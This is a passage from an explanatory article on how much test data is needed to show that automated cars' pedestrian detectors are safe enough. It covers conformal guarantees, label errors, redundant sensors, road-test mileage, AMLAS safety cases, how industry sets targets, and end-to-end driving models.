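AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong detections are. In rain, the threshold rejected almost the same fractions of wrong and correct detections as before, but there were more wrong ones to begin with. That alone would raise their share among accepted detections from 12% to about 17%, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The average share per frame rose more, from 9% to 17%, because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. The uncertainty scores themselves shifted between the datasets. The threshold from nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

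The study covers one detector design, one class of object and one way of measuring uncertainty. The nuScenes detectors had only about half the usual training. The rain label comes from a word in each recording's description and doesn't distinguish a downpour from a wet road, and the rainy recordings also differ in location and traffic. Patel and Jung therefore can't say that rain caused the change. Their data, counted by recording, also don't show that any threshold failed. They recommend treating a condition with an undetermined outcome as unverified and recording more data in that condition. This seems right, though a carmaker under time pressure may be tempted to treat an undetermined outcome as a pass.

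### Conformal methods and their assumptions

Learn then Test grew out of conformal prediction, a family of methods that add a safety margin to a model's output. For a detector, the team could measure how many pixels each predicted box must grow to contain the whole pedestrian, then enlarge all later boxes by one of the largest values. If the calibration set has 99 pedestrians and the team uses the largest value, a new box will contain its whole pedestrian with a probability of at least 99%.

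This takes only a third of the 299 cases above because the guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 pedestrians that the team might have drawn. For the set it did draw, there can be a 37% chance that the true share of adequate boxes is below 99%. With 299 pedestrians, that chance falls to 5%. A margin that fails only once in 10 million cases still needs about 10 million calibration cases.

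Conformal methods also assume that the calibration cases and later cases are interchangeable. Patel and Jung note that researchers who applied these methods to camera detectors took both sets of cases from the same dataset. If the car moves to a rainier city, the guarantee no longer holds unless the team knows how much more common each kind of input has become and can reweight its data.

Even without such a change, the guarantee holds only on average across all conditions. The team can calibrate each condition separately, but then each needs its own data. For the 96 combinations of weather, light, distance and age counted earlier, confirming a limit of 1% in each would take at least 28,704 independent cases in total. A margin also can't protect a pedestrian the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

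### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the ground truth as correct. If annotators mistakenly labelled one postbox as a pedestrian for every 999 real pedestrians, a perfect detector would appear to miss 0.1% of the labelled pedestrians. In a test of 2,995 cases that permits no misses, it would fail 95% of the time. The team can fix this by inspecting each apparent miss, since there are only a few.

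People whom the annotators overlooked are a worse problem. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the annotators overlook 100, mostly in shadow or partly hidden. The detector misses 9 of the 9,900 labelled people and 50 of the 100 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 0.09%, within a limit of 0.1%, but its true miss rate is 0.59%. Inspecting apparent misses would not reveal the 50 unlabelled people it missed, because neither the annotators nor the detector marked them. Finding them requires a second source, such as another team of annotators or a lidar.

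Unlabelled objects can also make a detector look worse than it is. At one threshold in Patel and Jung's study, 1,536 of the accepted boxes on KITTI counted as wrong, were inside the camera image and overlapped almost nothing that the annotators had marked. Some of these boxes may contain real cars that nobody labelled, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many. They excluded 2,454 detections on vans or in regions that KITTI leaves unlabelled.

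Testing on more images does not reduce the error caused by wrong labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and we don't know whether these mistakes raise or lower the measured miss rate, a test on 30 million images can't confirm a miss rate of one in 10 million.

### Testing two sensors separately

Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of test data needed. The driverless car with the invented error budget is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 5 million encounters, and confirming that directly would take about 15 million encounters. If the car has a camera and a lidar that fail independently, each is allowed to miss one in 2,200, which the developer could confirm with about 8,250 encounters per sensor.

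Gottschalk and colleagues make the same comparison for real traffic. They start from Germany's 2019 rate of road deaths, about 4 per billion km, and add assumptions about how much safer automated cars should be and what share of the risk may come from perception. On the most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and the labelling alone would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. On the least favourable assumptions, the cost in their table is 518,000 trillion euros, which they understate by a factor of ten in the text. With two independent systems, the test needs only 52 million frames on the most favourable assumptions.

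The saving largely disappears if the systems share even a few errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.01, which means they share about 1% of their errors when errors are rare, the favourable case requires 37 billion frames. To see what correlations are realistic, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. Five networks that saw handwritten digits from different angles, a crude stand-in for different sensors, had an average correlation of about 0.25. That correlation would reduce the data needed by a factor of four at most.

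These are toy tasks, and a camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit. But a developer who believes that the two sensors' errors are nearly independent has to prove it, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the proof takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. The system fails when both sensors fail, so showing that such cases are rare enough means showing that the system itself fails rarely enough. A developer can avoid collecting that much data only by arguing from engineering knowledge, for instance that darkness does not affect a lidar, and such an argument covers only the causes of failure that somebody has thought of.

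### Simulated and hand-picked cases

A simulator can easily produce 15 million encounters, but they are independent only in the features it varies. Even if the detector never missed any of SMIRK's three human figures, that sample of human appearance would rule out only failure rates above 63%. Gottschalk and colleagues see promise in networks that make simulated images look real, but note that the limited number of digital objects and environments remains a problem.

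Replaying recorded drives through new software is more realistic, and developers already do it. It saves them from driving the same distance again after each update, as long as the sensors stay the same. Betschinske and colleagues found no published method for converting old recordings to a new camera or mounting position, although one supplier has announced such a product.

A developer can also look for difficult cases on purpose. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose adding images of conditions that the test set lacks and keeping those that lower the measured performance. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a miss rate of 10% on images chosen for their difficulty doesn't estimate the miss rate on the road. The developer can't scale it down without knowing how common such images are.

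Bias is easier to correct when test data is chosen by driving condition. If rainy nights make up 1% of driving but half of the test data, the developer can measure the miss rate on rainy nights and give it a weight of 1% in the overall rate. The test then also has enough rainy nights to check a separate limit for that condition. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used such weighting in road tests. One reason is that so many properties of a route can affect the result.

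### Encounters instead of miles

Applying the rule of three to a whole vehicle gives very long test distances. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

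Waymo has since driven almost the smaller distance. It reports that its robotaxis covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Counting serious injuries as well as deaths greatly reduces the distance needed for such comparisons. Human drivers there have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's record is strong evidence about its cars as a whole, but it does not isolate the detector's miss rate, and a developer can't wait for such a record before its first release.

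Testing the detector on encounters can greatly reduce the driving needed. The invented car is allowed one crash from a missed pedestrian per 100 million hours, and confirming that rate on the road would take 300 million hours. The 15 million encounters that could replace this test, at five seconds each, would fill only about 21,000 hours of recordings. Nearly all of the reduction comes from leaving out the hours in which nobody crosses the road. To avoid driving those hours, the developer would have to collect the encounters another way, for example with cameras at busy crossings, and those cameras would have to produce images like the car's own.

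Even so, 15 million cases is far more than current datasets contain. Finding all 194,909 pedestrians in the European test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues would confirm a limit of about one miss in 65,000, if every pedestrian were an independent case. The detector test also relies on the budget's assumptions about how often pedestrians cross and how often a sustained miss ends in a crash, and unlike the road test, it would not reveal an error in either.

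In other cases, splitting the problem does not reduce the driving needed. The emergency braking system is allowed to brake without reason once per 2 million km, and confirming this rate takes about 6 million km. Betschinske and colleagues describe dividing the rate into two parts: how often the system wrongly predicts a collision, and how often such a prediction leads to braking. If only one wrong prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, the system may make one every 2,000 km, which takes only about 6,000 km to confirm. But the developer must also confirm that only one wrong prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. If each part gets half of the 5% error probability, this takes 3,688 wrong predictions without any braking. At one every 2,000 km, collecting them takes 7.4 million km, more than the direct test. The method saves driving only if the developer can use recordings from an earlier car and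 show that the new system's wrong predictions resemble those in the recordings.

Other methods get more information from each kilometre driven. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to measurements of how close the car came to colliding, then extrapolates to estimate how often it would collide. Researchers have used it to get plausible crash rates from much less driving, but the results depend heavily on how they measure closeness.

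Bayesian statistics can also shorten the test by combining the data with a starting assumption about the failure rate. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a common choice, Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to very low rates than a neutral assumption would. For the emergency braking system, it cuts the required distance from 6 million to 3.8 million km without any additional evidence about the system.

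## What an accuracy figure contributes to a safety argument

A safety case that relies on a detector has to support two claims: that the detector meets its target, such as missing at most one pedestrian in 1,000 within 50 m, and that a car whose detector meets this target is safe enough. Test data can support the first claim. The second also depends on the tracker, the brakes, the traffic and the acceptable risk, so a developer can't establish it by testing the detector on more images. SMIRK's developers supported the first claim with more than 158,000 images. Their main evidence for the second was 38 simulated encounters, all with a detector far better than the targets required.

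### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, the University of York's guide. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. *Scoping.* The team takes over the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have assigned to the component. These don't mention machine learning. An example is that the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 m away.
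2. *Requirements.* The team translates them into measurable properties of the model's output, such as finding people with an accuracy of at least 93% and placing them within 5 pixels of their true position.
3. *Data.* The team specifies what the data must contain, such as every kind of lighting in the ODD, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. *Learning.* Developers train candidate models, choose one and test it internally.
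5. *Verification.* Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model in the car, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and plan for the errors that remain.

Each stage produces part of the argument as a diagram, which divides claims into narrower claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence. Borg and colleagues count 34 pieces of evidence for the whole process.

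The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements assigned to it. In the second stage, this splits into the claims that the model meets the measurable requirements and that these are a valid translation of the assigned ones. Assumption A1.1 is that the vehicle's engineers assigned the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify. This division is sensible because a detector team can't judge the acceptable crash rate. But if the vehicle's safety case cites only the supplier's use of AMLAS, each document relies on the other and nobody has shown that the target is strict enough.

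To check the translation, Hawkins and colleagues recommend expert review or simulation. In the simulation, engineers build a system that meets the requirements and observe what happens. That system should only just meet them, unlike SMIRK in its tests.

The guide's examples show how much the accuracy required of a detector depends on the rest of the car. In the second stage, a pedestrian detector needs an accuracy of 93%. In the sixth, a requirement of 80% is acceptable because the car acts on the majority result from several frames. If each frame were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of nine frames would be right 98% of the time. But at ten frames a second, the car would need 0.9 seconds to collect them, and voting would not help anyone the detector missed in every frame. The 93% and 80% figures are illustrations, and the guide does not derive either from an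 acceptable level of risk.

### From a test score to a claim about the road

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) identifies six points where a safety case needs a further argument before a sceptical reader should accept it. Two concern the whole car, namely whether the assumptions about the ODD and the neighbouring components hold and whether the performance requirements are strict enough for the vehicle's safety. Two more concern the training process and the training data. The last two are whether the test data are good enough and whether the results support the performance claim.

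For the last two, they separate a pair of numbers that developers easily confuse. The *contract performance* is the required probability that the detector does its job on any input that satisfies the stated assumptions. The *measurement target* is the score it has to reach in the test. A test supports the claim only if

score > measurement target ⇒ P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) > contract performance.

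Suppose the contract performance is to find 99.9% of pedestrians in daylight, and the team tests the detector on 1,000 independent pedestrians. If the measurement target is also 99.9%, the detector passes with at most one miss. A detector that finds only 99.8%, missing twice as many people as permitted, would pass 41% of the time. The measurement target therefore has to be stricter than the contract performance, by an amount that depends on the size of the test.

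The published version of the formula is too weak. It requires the implication to hold for only one test set, and an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so any test set that the detector fails would satisfy the formula. Burton and colleagues say they wrote the formulas to stimulate discussion and don't claim the formulas are mathematically complete.

They also ask whether a test set could expose the detector's faults at all. They trained a small network on CityPersons and looked for internal features that respond to the lower half of a person. They then masked the lower half of the detected pedestrians in 383 images from Munich. The ten features they list were active in 80% to 85% of cases before masking and in 5% to 25% after. They are concerned that a detector can depend too heavily on people's legs and that a miss rate would not reveal this.

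The experiment is weak evidence on its own, because features chosen for their response to legs will become less active when the legs disappear, and because the table reports feature activity rather than missed detections. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues' later results for people with partly hidden legs suggest that the concern was justified. Burton and colleagues conclude that every method of evaluating a network has limits, and that developers who understand those limits may be able to combine several into a convincing argument.

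### Can anyone calculate the right threshold?

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the supplier Bosch doubt that accuracy figures can contribute much to a safety argument. Their 2020 paper, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, lists nine concerns about neural networks, the last of which is that common metrics ignore safety and count a harmless miss of a distant object as much as any other miss. Since no network will reach 100%, they consider a safety argument based on such averages "hardly possible". They add that in many cases nobody can calculate the metric value above which a network is safe, and they want the industry to agree on thresholds through standards.

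According to Willers and colleagues, counting harmless misses inevitably makes a network look less safe than it is. An average can also make a network look better than it is. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), which expanded the list to fourteen concerns, points out that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects gives an unreliable estimate of performance on the road. Two networks with the same average score can also have different weaknesses.

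Salay and colleagues, in their safety-case template, and the York researchers who studied lane keeping take the opposite approach and argue deductively. If the limits on hazards, misses and crashes per miss all hold, the limit on the crash rate follows. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these premises, so a reviewer has specific claims to check.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Willers and colleagues object to averages over all objects, while the deductive arguments use error rates for particular hazards. Willers and colleagues also propose counting only relevant objects and analysing misses over successive frames, which are the measures a deductive argument needs.

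Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can know the premises well enough. The published examples support the sceptics. The Karlsruhe calculation assumes that frames are independent, although Salay and colleagues knew that this fails for unusual cars, and the accuracy limit in the lane-keeping study did not come from a calculation. In the dissertation defended in December 2025, Feifel still found no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument for automated driving. But the sceptics' alternative, standard thresholds, hasn't worked either. Nearly seven years after Willers and colleagues called for them, the ISO standards contain none for pedestrian detection, and a common threshold would suit some cars badly because their trackers and brakes differ. A derivation with doubtful premises at least identifies the data that the developer should collect next.

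### How companies arrive at their numbers

Engineers disagree about this in practice too. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) analyse the same seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry. The participants could not reveal their actual targets for confidentiality reasons, so the studies show how companies set the numbers but not how strict those numbers are.

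One participant described a top-down process in which engineers start with a requirement such as at most one collision in a billion hours, sketch the parts of the system, and divide the requirement among smaller and smaller parts. Another thought it impossible to capture the behaviour of a self-driving car this way and expected to begin with rough requirements and refine them through road tests. A third asked whether recognising 99% of objects would be good enough, or whether a recall of 100% would be acceptable with a precision of only 50%, but neither paper reports an answer.

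The requirements that carmakers send to suppliers may not help. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues that customers usually ask for something very abstract, such as never missing a pedestrian, which the engineer then breaks down until every component has a feasible requirement. Carmakers also press suppliers for better-defined quality measures, which the suppliers find hard to provide. One participant's company chose its suppliers partly for their willingness to make changes without reopening the contract, rather than only for the lowest price or best accuracy.

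A carmaker and its supplier each need information that the other may not want to share. One participant pointed out that a carmaker in court has to prove it did more than believe its supplier. But *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), a separate study of ten interviews, quotes an engineer whose network was a black box because the supplier would not disclose the details. A carmaker in this position can still measure the detector's miss rate, but it will find it much harder to work out which conditions cause the misses, and therefore whether two sensors are likely to fail together.

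Written targets can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They report that accuracy thresholds and permitted uncertainties often lag behind the software, so the documents no longer match the system after retraining or a sensor change. All of these studies are small and draw mainly on Swedish companies or their partners, so they are evidence that the problems occur but not of how common they are.

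### Moving the burden to the rest of the car

A strict target makes it easy to argue that a detector meeting it is accurate enough, but hard to show that the detector meets it. The driverless car with the invented error budget may miss one pedestrian in 5 million encounters. A detector that met this limit by itself would satisfy the budget, but confirming that it did would take about 15 million encounters. Confirming a target of one miss in 1,000 encounters would take only about 3,000, but other parts of the car would then have to make up for all but one in 5,000 of the detector's misses, and the developer would need evidence that they do.

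Engineers deliberately loosen targets like this. One of Habibullah and colleagues' participants described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel to get reasonable requirements for each component, since they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. AMLAS also allows for this, but its note on redundancy refers to components that don't use machine learning. That restriction makes sense because two networks trained on similar images may miss the same people.

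A team whose model misses its target has the same options, along with some that change the model itself:

| Measure | Intended effect | What the team then has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add training data for the weak condition | Fewer misses there | No other condition or group has become worse |
| Lower the confidence threshold | Fewer misses | False alarms stay within their limit |
| Combine more frames | Brief misses do no harm | Misses are brief, and enough room to brake remains |
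| Add a sensor | The car reacts to people whom the detector missed | The sensors seldom fail together |
| Add a runtime monitor | The car notices unreliable output | The monitor recognises dangerous misses, and the car can respond safely |
| Drive more slowly | More time to detect people | The car slows wherever people may appear |
| Narrow the ODD | Fewer difficult encounters | The car recognises when it is leaving the ODD |

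Driving more slowly can give a detector much more time to find a pedestrian. Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² and can first detect a pedestrian at 50 m. At 60 km/h, it has 0.9 seconds before it must brake to stop in time. At 50 km/h, it has almost 1.9 seconds, which doubles the number of frames in which the same detector can find the pedestrian.

Monitors have drawbacks. An engineer told Heyn, Knauss and colleagues that requiring a second check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. SMIRK's filter had the same effect. Computers in cars also have little spare capacity for a monitor. If the monitor has a safety rating and the network doesn't, the team must also show that the network can't corrupt the monitor's memory or communications. Another participant objected to moving safety from the model to the monitor, and said that it should come from the combination of the two.

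Developers often narrow the ODD from the start of development. A participant in the other Swedish study described looking for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, restricting the function, and repeating this until all the remaining conditions were acceptable. The final ODD therefore partly reflects what the detector can't do. A customer can't tell from the detector's recall within that ODD alone how many roads and hours the developer had to exclude to reach that figure.

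If none of these measures works, the team can't release the function. A safety case in which this outcome is impossible offers little assurance.

### Targets that follow the model

If engineers keep breaking down a requirement until every component has a feasible one, critics can reasonably ask whether the resulting targets limit the risk or merely describe what the model already achieves. The published cases give some grounds for this concern. SMIRK's developers tested five-image sequences against a looser limit than the written requirement, and the complete system met only the looser one. The lane-keeping study based its accuracy limit partly on test results.

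The defence for loosening an accuracy target is that nobody can know at the outset what a network will be able to do. Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to go back and forth between the stages, and state that a failed verification may be a reason to reconsider the requirements. Loosening the target is legitimate if the vehicle's acceptable risk stays fixed and something else compensates for the change.

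Real compensation can be hard to recognise. In the invented car's budget, half of all sustained misses end in a crash. Suppose the detector has these misses twice as often as the budget allows. The developer could lower the car's speed until only a quarter of them end in a crash, and the car would meet its limit again. Or the developer could re-examine the traffic data and conclude that three quarters of pedestrians get out of the way, instead of half. Both changes give the same calculated result, but the second leaves the car as dangerous as before. The new estimate might be correct, but a reviewer should still ask whether the developer would have revisited it if the detector had passed.

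Testing one version after another, like trying many thresholds, also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If ten versions all miss slightly too many pedestrians and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 40%, even if each is tested on new data. Reusing the same data can make this probability higher because, as Willers and colleagues warn, developers tend to keep training until the network reaches its goal on the test set. AMLAS requires the verification data to be kept from the developers, but this helps only until they learn the result and try again.

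Under the ALARP principle, the developer has to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so what a model can achieve is relevant to setting the accuracy target. This is a reason to make the target stricter when a better model becomes available, but it doesn't justify loosening the target because the current model is worse than expected.

### Checking the assumptions after release

ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor a system in operation to check their earlier risk estimates and identify new risks as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give electric scooters as an example. Many datasets contain none, so a detector will generally label a rider as a pedestrian, which counts as a hit if the test has no separate class for riders. But riders move faster than pedestrians. A car at 60 km/h covers 50 m in three seconds, and in that time a scooter at 20 km/h travels 17 m and a person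 walking at 5 km/h travels about 4 m. A planner that uses walking speed to predict the rider's position could therefore fail even if the detector's miss rate is zero.

A fleet can check some of the assumptions behind a target long before it can check the crash rate. The target for the hypothetical car assumes that it must brake for a crossing pedestrian 0.1 times an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours of driving would include about 100 such events, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. If the true rate is 0.3, the permitted probability of a sustained miss falls to a third of its original value, and the developer can learn this almost 300 million hours before the fleet could confirm the crash rate.

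Hyundai's recall in May 2026 shows that field data can disprove an assumption that testing the detector would not have checked. The vehicles braked too early for objects that were really there, so counting false boxes would not have revealed the problem.

The recall also shows how hard it is to compare complaints with a numerical limit. Suppose the 421,078 cars had driven 10,000 km each and Hyundai had accepted one needless braking event per 2 million km, the limit in the invented example for ISO 21448. That limit would have allowed the fleet about 2,100 such events, and the recall lists 376 reports. The fleet was therefore within the limit only if more than about 18% of affected drivers complained. A developer who wants to use field data as evidence therefore has to record the events automatically.

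Manufacturers often fix problems found in the field by updating the software. Willers and colleagues recommend collecting unfamiliar inputs from the fleet, retraining the network at the company and validating it before sending it to the cars. The retrained network needs new evidence that it meets the accuracy target, but the argument that the target is strict enough remains valid provided that the car, its ODD and the traffic have not changed.

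### When one network does the driving

Some newer systems have no separate detector. They use an end-to-end driving model, a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering and braking commands. Saeeda and Abraham, whose participants described a move towards such designs, warn that companies often change the architecture before they revise the formal requirements. A company may then be left with a requirement for 99% recall that doesn't apply to any component.

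Some end-to-end models, such as UniAD, still produce a list of objects before they output a path, and a team can measure the list's recall. But a correct list doesn't guarantee that the later layers use it properly. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two end-to-end models, LEAD and SimLingo, in scenarios that included jaywalkers, hidden pedestrians and roadworks. Both responded unsafely to pedestrians who entered the road late and often ran red lights in clear, sunny weather. The study was designed to diagnose cases in which a model could observe the hazard but still acted unsafely, and a detection target would not prevent those.

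The developer can instead set the target for the car's behaviour, for example that it fails to brake in time for at most one pedestrian in 5 million encounters. This is closer to what matters, and the developer no longer has to translate a crash rate into a target for boxes and frames. But testing is harder. A team can test a detector on recorded images because its output doesn't affect the next image, whereas testing a driving model requires a simulator or a real car because its output does affect the next image. If the car fails, the team also can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and planned the wrong path.

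Published evidence falls far short of such a target. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds that most public papers offer better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and expects practical systems to need additional mechanisms that constrain or monitor the network while it drives. *Argus* (2025) describes one such mechanism, which takes over from the model on predicting a hazard. Added to three end-to-end models, it prevented 64% of safety violations, which is a useful improvement but a reduction by a factor of less than three.

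Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to learned driving models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes argument patterns for models that combine vision, language and action, drawing on SimLingo. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving. This method requires developers to write down counterarguments, called defeaters, alongside their claims. For example, a defeater for the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians might be that it brakes only because the car in front does. To rule this out, the developer would have to test whether the car brakes for pedestrians when there is no car in front.

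Such a car may still use a conventional detector as an independent safeguard that can apply the brakes. The accuracy the detector needs would then depend on the driving model's failures. If the driving model fails to react to one pedestrian in 10,000, the detector may miss at most one in 500 of the pedestrians the model fails to react to, to keep the total at one in 5 million. The detector's recall on ordinary test images would be poor evidence for this, because the people the driving model overlooks are probably harder to see than most. To confirm the figure directly, the developer would need about 1,500 cases in which the driving model failed, which would take 15 million encounters to collect.
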